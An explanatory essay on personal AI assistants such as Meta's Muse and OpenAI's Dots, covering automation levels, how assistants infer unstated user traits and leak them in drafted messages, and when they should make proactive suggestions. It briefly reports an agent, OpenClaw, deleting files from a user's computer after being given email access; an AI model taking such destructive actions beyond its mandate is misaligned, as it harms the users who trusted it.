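# Personal AI assistants and the gradual handover of everyday judgment

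## What personal AI assistants do and what it means to hand over a judgment

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that keeps a memory of one user, is available throughout the day, and can advise or act on that user's affairs. It runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot such as ChatGPT, but it also has access to the user's email, calendar and other accounts. In the autumn of 2026, millions of people in North America set one up. They use it for errands such as claiming a refund, finding a hotel or answering a message. Many errands involve a small judgment about what to do, say, buy or believe, often with no single right answer. A person who lets the assistant run the errand may also hand over some of this everyday judgment, usually without ever agreeing to.

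With a chatbot that only answers, the user has to notice a problem, put it into words, ask, and then act on the answer. A personal assistant can take over some of these steps. It can draw on its memory and connected accounts for facts the user never typed into a chat, and it can make proactive suggestions, which are advice or proposed actions that nobody requested. The investor and blogger Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, thinks this last ability separates the new assistants from Siri and Alexa. He argues that people who can ask a system for anything often ask for nothing, and that an unprompted message helps them start.

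### The products of late 2026

OpenAI tried out unprompted messages a year before the present wave. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* described the September 2025 preview of ChatGPT Pulse for subscribers to the company's expensive Pro plan. Pulse did research on its own and delivered a fresh set of cards each day, drawing on past chats, the user's feedback and, if the user connected them, email and calendar. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that it would help people "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". Pulse gave users material to read and left any action to them.

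Muse goes further. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it in the United States in September 2026, for people aged 18 and over according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* gives the example of a dinner party, for which Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggests a menu, and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Muse can also open a browser, fill in forms, book travel, negotiate a bill and pay at a checkout, and it keeps working after the user closes the app.

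Meta's Muse asks its user before it sends an email or buys something. When Muse proposes an action, a second program called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Users can let Muse read a service without writing to it, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. Muse takes lower-risk actions that the user authorised earlier without asking again. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not require approval for everything because people who must approve every small step may start to approve by reflex.

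OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which *Introducing dots* described as "always-on agents". Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it begins with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and then learns how that person likes to work. In late October, Dots also began texting some American users updates that might be relevant to them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a typical example from December, in which a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

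The approval a Dot needs depends on the action. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide that a security site compiled from OpenAI's help pages, a Dot asks before it signs in to a website with a saved password, and OpenAI designed it to ask before a payment or a booking. Users must change passwords and transfer money themselves. In the United States, Plus and Pro subscribers approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). After one approved sign-in, the Dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many visits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which users write themselves, and a separate check before a Dot acts. It says these measures are meant to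 help "keep important decisions in your hands".

A Muse user can tell the assistant to forget a particular thing, but a Dot owner cannot currently view or delete the assistant's individual memories.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, reported that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and a little over 4 million used it in some way. About a million people therefore used the assistant in a given week without asking it anything, presumably by reading or approving what it had sent them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that by late October about a quarter of those who had created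 a Muse used it daily, according to a Ukrainian news site (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of what they buy through it, so the company will have a financial interest in suggestions that lead to a purchase.

It is less clear how many people use Dots. At first an individual needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. When Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the limited initial release, Altman cited the computing power that Dots consume and the wish to learn how people would use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Siegler names GrokBot, Copilot, Anthropic's Duet and the start-up Instinct as competitors.

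### Four steps in a decision

Ruth, an invented user, has connected her email, calendar and messages to an assistant of this kind. On Thursday afternoon her friend Tom writes to invite her to supper the next evening. Her calendar shows three late meetings that week, and she has sent several messages after midnight, so the assistant infers that she is tired, though she has not told anyone this. Before she opens Tom's message, her phone shows a notification suggesting that she may want to keep Friday free after a heavy week. Below it is a warm draft reply declining Tom's invitation, with thanks and the hope of another evening soon. Ruth reads the draft, thinks it sounds right and presses Send.

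The assistant followed the rules that Meta and OpenAI describe, because it asked and Ruth approved. Breaking the decision into its parts helps show how much of it was hers.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, sets out the standard way to divide up the work a machine can take over from a person. The paper, which is about systems such as aircraft cockpits and air traffic control, distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Its main point is that each function can be automated to a different degree. A designer can automate the analysis almost completely and leave the selection to a human, or the reverse.

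Everyday life adds a first step, because Ruth must realise that she has something to decide, whereas an air traffic controller's task is already defined. Her four steps are therefore noticing that there is a decision to make, gathering information (which includes analysing it), choosing, and acting.

For the later steps, the three researchers used a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had developed in the 1970s. The table applies it to Tom's invitation.

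| Level | What the machine does | Tom's invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Ruth reads the message and answers it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Accept, decline, ask who else is coming, propose another day |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decline, or propose next week |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "You may want to keep Friday free" |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the human approves | A finished refusal with a Send button |
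| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to stop it | The refusal goes out at six unless Ruth cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | "I've declined Tom's invitation" |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Ruth finds out if she asks about Friday |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it selects to do so | Ruth may or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Ruth has no say |

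Ruth's case sits at level 5, the middle of the scale, as do most of the purchases and emails for which Muse and Dots require approval. But the level describes only the end of the process, and the assistant had completed three of the four steps before the approval button appeared. It raised the matter as a question about rest. If Ruth had opened Tom's message first, she might have asked herself whether she would like to see him. The assistant then gathered the facts, which included the late meetings but not the tone of Tom's voice when they last spoke, or that Ruth felt bad about cancelling on him in the spring. Finally, it put forward one option.

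An assistant can also take over a single step. The Dot that spots the cheaper television only notices it, and its owner can still weigh the refund as carefully as they like. The main risk at this step is that someone who leaves their inbox to an assistant may never consider the matters it fails to flag. In apartment hunting, another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant gathers listings by watching for those that match a budget and some preferences, and the user picks from them. The assistant takes over choosing when it recommends a single item and the user takes it. If Ruth reads Tom's message, thinks it over and says "tell him I can't come", the assistant writes and sends the whole email, but it is only acting on a judgment that is entirely hers.

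So acting is the step a person can hand over with the least loss of their own judgment, and it is also the one approval rules restrict most tightly. Companies have good reason for these rules. A wrong payment is hard to undo, and Axios reports that an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from the computer of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email. But approval rules give users little control over the steps before an action. Access settings limit what the assistant can gather, and Muse users can set how often it scans and messages them, but neither gives users a say in which considerations the assistant puts first.

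Users may draw the line in the same place. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, the technology reviewer Radochia (2026) had Muse scan his email for things he had missed, and it found several. It also searched eBay for old electronics in the way he had told it to, and he spent a few dollars on its recommendations, though he said he did not know whether this was a good thing. Muse planned the stops on a drive to Florida and picked hotels within his budget, but he did not yet trust it to complete the bookings. This is one person's account of a few weeks' use, and the stakes were low.

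### Delegation, reliance and deliberation

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that Altman presented Dots as something people can "delegate" work to. Delegation, in the strict sense, means knowingly giving a decision to someone or something else while keeping the power to take it back. Ruth would have delegated if she had told the assistant in September to turn down Friday invitations after a heavy week and to let her know each time. She would know the rule and could cancel it. That arrangement is at level 7 on the ten-point scale, higher than her actual one, in which she set no rule and only received a draft. The level of automation therefore doesn't determine whether a person has delegated a decision.

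On Thursday, Ruth relied on the assistant, meaning that she acted on its output, whether or not she had intended to beforehand. Reliance can be sensible. If the assistant is right that she needs the rest, following its advice serves her well. It becomes over-reliance when her own judgment or a quick check would have done better.

Deliberation means considering options and reasons before settling on one. A person can deliberate and still rely on an assistant. Ruth might have stopped over the draft for a minute, asked herself whether she really was tired, thought of Tom, and then sent it. The assistant's log would show the same approval whether or not she had done this. Choosing without deliberation is not always a loss, since people made most of their small decisions out of habit long before they had assistants. The loss depends on what Ruth would have done without the suggestion. If she would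 have sent Tom an automatic "sorry, shattered", the assistant displaced very little deliberation.

### Three kinds of loss

People who worry about handing judgment to an assistant may have quite different harms in mind. The most obvious is a worse outcome. Suppose Ruth misses supper with Tom, who wanted company because he had lost his job. She would have enjoyed herself, and the friendship cools a little. People can often say afterwards which hotel or television would have been the better choice. That is much harder with an invitation, because nobody sees the evening that did not happen, and reasonable people differ on how much a friend's supper should count against a night's sleep.

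A second harm is weaker skill, which would develop too gradually to show on any one day. After two years of ready-made replies, Ruth might find it difficult to refuse a friend gracefully, or to tell from her own state whether she is too tired to go out. Evidence is needed to establish whether this happens and whether it matters for a given skill. Some losses matter little, and few people regret no longer being able to read a paper timetable. A test would measure Ruth's unaided performance, meaning how well she decides without the assistant.

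The remaining harm concerns whose choice it was. Suppose that Ruth sleeps ten hours, wakes up glad of it, and can still write a fine letter, but that she would have gone if she had read Tom's message first, because she generally puts friends before rest and is content to do so. Then her evening followed the assistant's ranking of reasons, which she would have rejected if anyone had put it to her. Advice alone does not cause this harm. A sister who said "you look exhausted, stay in" might have swayed Ruth just as much, but Ruth would have known that she was hearing her sister's opinion. The harm is also harder to pin down if the suggestions gradually change what Ruth wants, since after enough quiet Fridays she may sincerely prefer them.

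These harms can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A more accurate assistant would give Ruth better evenings, but it would also give her less reason to work out for herself how she wants to spend them.

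## How an assistant infers what its user has not said

Ruth's assistant concluded from her calendar and the times of her messages that she was tired. Researchers call this attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person, such as age, income or health, from data that does not state it. The assistant based its suggestion to keep Friday free on that conclusion, so it matters whether the conclusion was true and whether Ruth could have found out that the assistant had drawn it.

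### From messages to a user profile

An assistant's inferences start with whatever it can read. For ChatGPT, this can include past chats, details the user asked it to remember, standing instructions, uploaded files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

A model can work through this material in two stages. It first extracts facts that the user stated, then draws conclusions from them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates these stages and gives the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help her write a short email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can use general knowledge of how workplaces operate to make a plausible guess at all three.

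Developers can ask a model in ordinary English to infer what a user has not said. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a research prompt for listing a user's personal attributes from a conversation, each with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.9 and above are for things the user made very clear, while scores below 0.3 are for guesses that are "very speculative but plausible". The prompt instructs the model to list stable traits exhaustively and leave out one-time statements. A commercial assistant may run on different instructions, but any system meant to know its user over months needs something like these. They encourage a model to mistake a bad week for a lasting trait and to keep its weak guesses.

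A background process then merges the new items with the old ones, removes duplicates and shortens the result. This produces the user profile, the stored or computed description of the user that shapes the assistant's answers.

A language model has no memory of the user when it starts a reply, so the last step is for the software to put the relevant parts of the profile into its context, the text the model reads before it answers. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested five current models with a context that held the user's memories, one per line, followed by an incoming message and a request to draft a reply. LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, an outsider's reconstruction that predates the current system, describes a similar arrangement, with stored facts and brief notes on past chats placed before the current conversation. The model cannot distinguish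 a line recording something Ruth said from a line recording a guess about her unless the developer marks the difference.

### ChatGPT's "Dreaming" memory

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list of saved facts. It depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and its entries went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which drew on the user's chat history. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a much more capable version in June 2026, first for paying subscribers in the United States. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users by about four-fifths and planned to extend the system to them over the following weeks.

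Unlike a list, the new memory draws on many conversations at once, so an entry need not correspond to any one thing the user said. It picks up context without the user asking it to remember anything. It also updates entries over time, so after the trip, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. In an example from OpenAI, the older kind of memory lacked this update and recommended late-night takeaways in Singapore to someone who had already flown home to California.

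OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts, follows preferences and keeps up to date as time passes. It reports better recall and a substantial improvement in keeping up to date. It describes no test that counts how many of ChatGPT's conclusions a user would reject.

Users can read a summary of the main information ChatGPT holds about them, and correct it by typing a correction or highlighting a passage to change. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a subject but leaves the underlying chat, file or email in place. To remove something completely, a user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete the chats and files that contain it, and disconnect any app that holds it. Some users can switch back to the old list. Temporary chats neither create nor update memories.

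OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources it does not display individually. A separate "Sources" list can appear under a reply to show which chats or emails contributed to it, but this list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". So Ruth could read her whole summary, find nothing wrong, and still receive advice based on a false assumption about her. The owner of a Dot can check even less because they cannot see its individual memories.

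In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the older lists of 80 users, who had requested copies of their data under European law and donated them. For 96% of the memories, the researchers found no request to remember anything. About half described the user's mind, mostly wishes and goals, and one recorded a fear of failure in career decisions.

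A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased from the user's words and another 14% as logical inferences. It rated the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, although some of those may have come from uploaded files the model was not given. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored the claim that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend.

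Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share of unrequested entries, 95% of 7,051 memories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also describe memories that recorded passing complaints as lasting ones. For example, a question about a cough became a note that the user has a persistent dry cough. OpenAI has said that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. But Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants. OpenAI's current help page says only that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

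### What a model can work out, and what its messages give away

Attribute inference is older than chatbots. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted personal traits from the pages people had liked on Facebook. To do this, they needed a statistical model fitted to a large group of people whose traits they already knew. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave Reddit comments to general-purpose language models, which inferred attributes such as location, age and income without any training for the task. Those models are now long out of date, but general-purpose models still don't need special training to make such inferences, so any model good enough to draft Ruth's email can also guess at her health.

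A conversation gives a model more information than a comment does. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used 240 profiles from a national American health survey. One model, instructed to treat personal details as private, played each person in a chat about their troubles, and another played the chatbot. A model that saw only the transcript then tried to recover 21 attributes of the person, including age, occupation, marital status and history of counselling.

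On average, it recovered about 7 of the 21 with its first guess and 8.5 within three guesses. In the worst case, it recovered 11 from one transcript on the first guess and 15 within three. That transcript pointed to a 43-year-old woman in medical practice who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had stopped seeing a counsellor. People in serious distress were no more exposed than others.

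These figures come from synthetic chats, which revealed as many attributes as real counselling transcripts but more about mental health and less about age, sex and education. The three-guess score also overstates accuracy, because one attribute, the level of distress, has only three possible values. The simulated person had stated some of the recovered facts outright, so the study measures everything a chat reveals, not only what has to be inferred.

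An assistant that writes to other people can reveal what it knows about its user. Huang and colleagues built InferPriv to test for this. They gave each model a fictional user's memories, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute such as diabetes, Judaism or low income, and asked it to answer a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a meal. They counted only tasks that the model could complete without using the sensitive records. A separate model then read the reply and gave up to three guesses about the sender. In one example, the assistant asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, though it never mentions diabetes.

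The test covered 950 cases, with and without an instruction not to overshare. The table shows the share of cases in which a reply named the attribute and the share in which the second model could guess it.

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
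| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Under the privacy instruction, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but many of the clues remained. Each figure describes the worst of five drafts, so a single message would leak less often. To rule out lucky hits, the researchers also subtracted the correct guesses that the second model made when the memories held no sensitive records. Removing the name of the condition from the records made almost no difference under the privacy instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol could infer the condition from a list of medical supplies, and so could the reader of its message. Products such as Muse and Dots add their own checks, which this test did not include.

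This means a polite refusal can reveal more than Ruth intends. If the draft to Tom had mentioned an early night, he might have made the same guess as the assistant, and Ruth would have confirmed it by sending the draft.

### Why most flags for a rare trait can be wrong

A model that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 5% of users have a chronic sleep disorder, and a detector looks for it in calendars and message times. The detector flags 90% of the people who have the disorder (its sensitivity) and passes over 90% of the people who don't (its specificity).

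Among 1,000 users, 50 have the disorder, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who do not have it. So 95 of the 140 flags, or about two in three, are wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. Write D for having the disorder and F for receiving a flag:

P(D | F) = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.140 ≈ 0.32

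The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of a disorder from 5% to 32%. The mistake is to record the disorder in the profile as a fact. The result depends heavily on how common the trait is. If half of all users had the disorder, nine in ten flags would be correct. At 5%, raising the detector's specificity to 99% would reduce the share of flags that are wrong to about 17%.

An assistant that builds a full profile looks for many traits, and the errors add up. If it checked each user for twenty unrelated traits, each held by 5% of people, and was right 90% of the time whether or not the user had the trait, the average profile would contain 0.9 true labels and 1.9 false ones.

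More evidence helps if it adds new information. A second independent signal of the same quality would raise the chance of the disorder from 32% to 81%. But Ruth's late meetings and late messages may both come from one deadline, which would make them little more than one signal. A stored conclusion also adds no new evidence when the model rereads it a month later. Dash and colleagues found that 70% of the wording in ChatGPT's memories matched text from the same conversation and its memories, rising to 84% when they included memories from earlier conversations. They suggest that old memories may influence new ones.

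Unlike this detector, a language model could consider how common a trait is and avoid inferring it when the evidence is weak. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives reason to doubt that current models do so reliably. The paper checked 143,616 claims that 12 models made about users for inferences that went beyond the evidence. In a small follow-up over several rounds of conversation, 9 of the 12 steadily added roughly 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round. Asking the models to check themselves may not help. Those that reported the least over-inference tended to be the ones an outside judge criticised most, although with only 12 models that pattern could be chance.

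### How a wrong label changes later advice

A false label can affect an answer before the user sees any of it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, for instance by adding a diet or a location to a search for restaurants. If the diet is wrong, the search leaves out suitable restaurants, and the user never learns that they were left out. In terms of Ruth's four steps, the profile has already limited what information the assistant gathers before it reaches the choice.

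The label can then influence the recommendation. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of stereotypes in AI advice, gave models personal dilemmas with no single right answer and varied how the user was described. The models were more likely to tell a user to skip a social event if the description said "introverted". The researchers had thought the reverse quite possible, since a model might reason that introverts should make more of an effort to see people. If Ruth's assistant has labelled her an introvert because of a few quiet weeks, it will lean towards declining invitations, and each refusal will seem merely polite.

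Even an accurate user profile can make a model perform worse. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested how well 15 models understood emotional situations, with and without a user profile in memory. The profile changed the results significantly for 11 models, and nearly all of those did worse. The models gave too much weight to irrelevant facts about the user.

Old or misplaced memories have similar effects. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an assistant that was asked for material on Indian classical music and tied its answer to the user's former interest in the Pacific Islands. It also warns about models applying accurate memories of the user to other people, such as carrying the user's liking for quick decisions into a shared choice. People who use AI companions describe the experience in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), and one complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks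 I am very guarded."

That user could at least see the label, because the companion talked about it. An assistant that drafts emails doesn't need to mention what it has inferred. Ruth judges the draft by how it sounds, and a graceful refusal sounds right whether or not she is tired. When she approves it, the system adds her approval to the data it uses to learn about her, so a wrong guess can end up with more evidence behind it. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Amanda Caswell writes that users can spot and delete a wrong fact they stated, but an assumption the system made quietly is the hardest kind of error to see.

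### What users expect and what they accept

People could guard against such errors if they knew what an AI system could infer from their words, but mostly they don't. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight attributes an AI system could infer from each. Every text revealed one attribute, which participants identified 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and worst on occupation, which only about a fifth of them spotted. They also suspected many inferences that the texts did not support. People who used chatbots every day did no better than occasional users.

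One of the texts makes their difficulty easy to understand. Its writer says that after turning 30, they got more respect for driving people around. A model infers from this that the writer is a taxi driver, though the writer would probably think they had only said something about turning 30.

Many people are more curious than upset when they see what a model can infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of these inferences. They judged 77% accurate and gave an average comfort score of 4 out of 5. One participant compared the tool to a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these were wrong, such as a pattern of behaviour inferred from a single request. Others were correct but touched on something the person wanted hidden. Participants also thought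 that about one in seven of the accurate inferences was not worth the system having.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences they had not expected, which scored 1.7 for comfort, than with those they had expected, which scored 3.2. The earlier survey suggests that people are poor at predicting inferences, so unpleasant surprises are likely to be common.

Comfort also depended on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve its conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when an outside tool used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants felt they had made a bargain with the company but not with the others. That distinction is less clear with a personal assistant, because the company that holds the profile also takes the actions and, in Meta's case, plans to earn a percentage of the purchases. Participants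 did not rate that combination. The sample was also small and unusually familiar with AI, and the study's tool only approximated what a commercial assistant might infer.

### Technical defences and their cost

One defence is to rewrite a text before sending it to remove the revealing detail, but ordinary users are not good at this. Wang and colleagues told survey participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning, and 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same task, succeeded with half of the texts. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded with 24% when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general.

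Most people paraphrased, which tends to leave the clue in place. One participant who changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides" still sounded like a taxi driver. Making the wording vaguer, removing the detail, or replacing it with something more general worked better. With every method, the rewrites that succeeded changed the original meaning more than those that failed.

Automated rewriting can do more to prevent a model from inferring personal attributes from text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model guesses an attribute and explains its reasoning step by step. The method also finds the words that most influenced the guess, and a second model then edits those parts of the text. These steps repeat until the clues fade. GPT-4o, by now an old model, guessed correctly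 71% of the time on the original texts and about 28% on the edited ones, though a stronger attacker might recover more. The edited texts scored about 87 out of 100 for readability and for keeping the original meaning without inventing anything.

The protection varied by attribute. In a test on another older model, the share of correct guesses fell from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 51% to 41% for income and from 79% to 53% for gender. When an attribute has only a few possible values, a model can guess well from very little information.

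Dash and colleagues applied the same idea to questions for a chatbot. Their system turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of these rewrites stopped their models from attributing sensitive facts to the user, while the question kept its general intent.

A score for preserved meaning does not measure whether the answer is as good. Someone who asks about quitting in general gets general advice that doesn't account for their history or what they have already tried. OpenAI's announcement shows the difference with an example chosen to sell its memory feature. A diver asks what equipment they need to control their underwater flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the diver has to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names a part that fits their camera.

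Rewriting is also poorly suited to a personal assistant. It was designed to keep a stranger from learning too much from a text, but Ruth wants her assistant to be well informed. And she has no sentence to rewrite, because the clues were in her calendar and the times of her messages. She could disconnect the calendar, but then the assistant could not warn her about conflicting appointments.

Defences on the assistant's side have fewer drawbacks in some respects. In InferPriv, the instruction not to overshare reduced leaks from every model and barely affected how often the replies met the user's stated needs. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that rate went from 95.1% to 94.8%. Extra reasoning before the reply did little to remove the remaining clues. Huang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, having a second model edit replies before they are sent and using a filter to withhold any memory the task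 does not need.

Such a filter could also protect the user from a wrong label, because a guess that never reaches the model's context cannot affect its advice. It would work well for booking a flight, where most of the profile is plainly irrelevant. Tom's invitation is harder because choosing whether to include Ruth's tiredness in the context means judging whether being tired is a reason to stay in, which is a large part of Ruth's decision.

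## How an assistant decides when to make a suggestion

Once an assistant has guessed that Ruth is tired, it must decide whether to tell her anything and what to offer if it does. These decisions affect each other, since a finished refund request may justify an interruption that a vague reminder would not. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on assistants that take the initiative, therefore treats them as one choice between staying silent, asking a question, offering help such as a draft, and acting. It also assigns a value to staying silent, because an assistant that waits can learn more and speak later.

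### A threshold for speaking

The classic rule for when to make a suggestion comes from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that worked alongside Outlook, the company's email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It then compared the expected value of helping with the expected value of doing nothing.

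Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Let b be the benefit of speaking, compared with silence, if they do want it, and c the cost of speaking if they don't. The expected gain from speaking is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the assistant should speak when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

Suppose that wanted help does three times as much good as an unwanted interruption does harm, so that b = 3 and c = 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. This rule is permissive. Suggestions made at exactly 25% will be unwelcome three times out of four, but the rule allows them because the benefit of the fourth makes up for the other three.

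The values change with the situation. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating, which raises c. If c rises to 3, the threshold rises to 0.5. Missing a chance to help matters more when the user is in a hurry, which raises b and lowers the threshold. LookOut's users could set these values or the thresholds themselves.

LookOut also had to decide when to offer help. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so the program waited longer before offering it. It could also learn how long to wait for a particular user by recording how long they read before opening the calendar. Ruth's assistant notified her before she had opened Tom's message, so she had no time to read it first.

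The rule works better for scheduling meetings than for deciding whether to accept an invitation. LookOut guessed whether someone wanted to schedule a meeting and left them to choose whether to attend. Ruth had no preference yet about Friday, so her assistant had no settled goal to guess. It could estimate how likely she was to accept a suggestion to decline, but that is different from guessing what she wanted, and the suggestion itself can change that likelihood.

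### Adding a cost for displaced deliberation

In Horvitz's rule, a suggestion that the user wanted has no cost. But a wanted suggestion can still replace thinking that the user would otherwise have done. To illustrate this, let d be the cost of the deliberation that a suggestion displaces, and charge it every time the assistant speaks. The expected gain becomes

p × b − (1 − p) × c − d

and the threshold becomes

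p > (c + d) ÷ (b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, setting d = 1 doubles the threshold to 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If d is as large as b, the threshold reaches 1 and the assistant should never make a suggestion.

The value of d would differ between errands. Few people care about spending time working out a shop's refund policy themselves, so for the cheaper television d might be close to zero and the threshold would stay near 0.25. For Tom's invitation, d might be 1 and the threshold would be higher. If an assistant estimated a 40% chance that Ruth wanted help in each case, it would tell her about the television and stay quiet about Friday.

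Nobody has measured d, and treating it as fixed is a simplification. If there was only an even chance that Ruth would have thought about the invitation without a suggestion, the expected loss is half as large and the threshold falls to 0.375. A suggestion can also start deliberation, for example by reminding her of a message she had forgotten. Then d would be negative, and the assistant should make suggestions more readily.

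Including d can also change what the assistant should offer. Horvitz let LookOut ask the user a question when its confidence was too low to act. Suppose a question such as "Do you want help with Tom's invitation?" has a value of 2 if Ruth wants help and −0.5 if she doesn't. Without d, the assistant should stay silent if the probability that she wants help is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and about 0.33, and offer the finished draft if it is higher. Then set d = 1 for the draft and d = 0 for the question, assuming that a question leaves her thinking intact. With these numbers, the draft never does better than the question, however likely it is that she wants help.

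### What current designs count as a cost

Recent designs weigh several drawbacks of helping, but they have no separate term for its effect on the user's deliberation. Tang and colleagues subtract penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy from the benefits of helping. Those benefits include long-term ones that the user would endorse, and a designer could count deliberation among them. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant that chooses between silence, a quick explanation and fuller help that draws on its memory. It subtracts a penalty for help that is unnecessary, badly timed or irrelevant.

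Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a threshold very close to Horvitz's. Their system estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it. It speaks if the chance of acceptance is greater than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help)

If missed help is weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold for making a suggestion is 0.25 when the need for help is certain and 0.4 when it is 50% likely. The training also penalises disrupting the user and using computing power for extra reasoning. On a benchmark of recorded coding, writing and daily activities, a panel of language models judged 23% of the system's suggestions unwanted, compared with 52% for the older model GPT-4o.

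The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. When Fu and colleagues used uncalibrated estimates of need, a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the moments when help was needed, while their formula caught 72% and gave slightly more false alarms. An assistant that stores weak guesses about its user as facts is likely to have the same problem.

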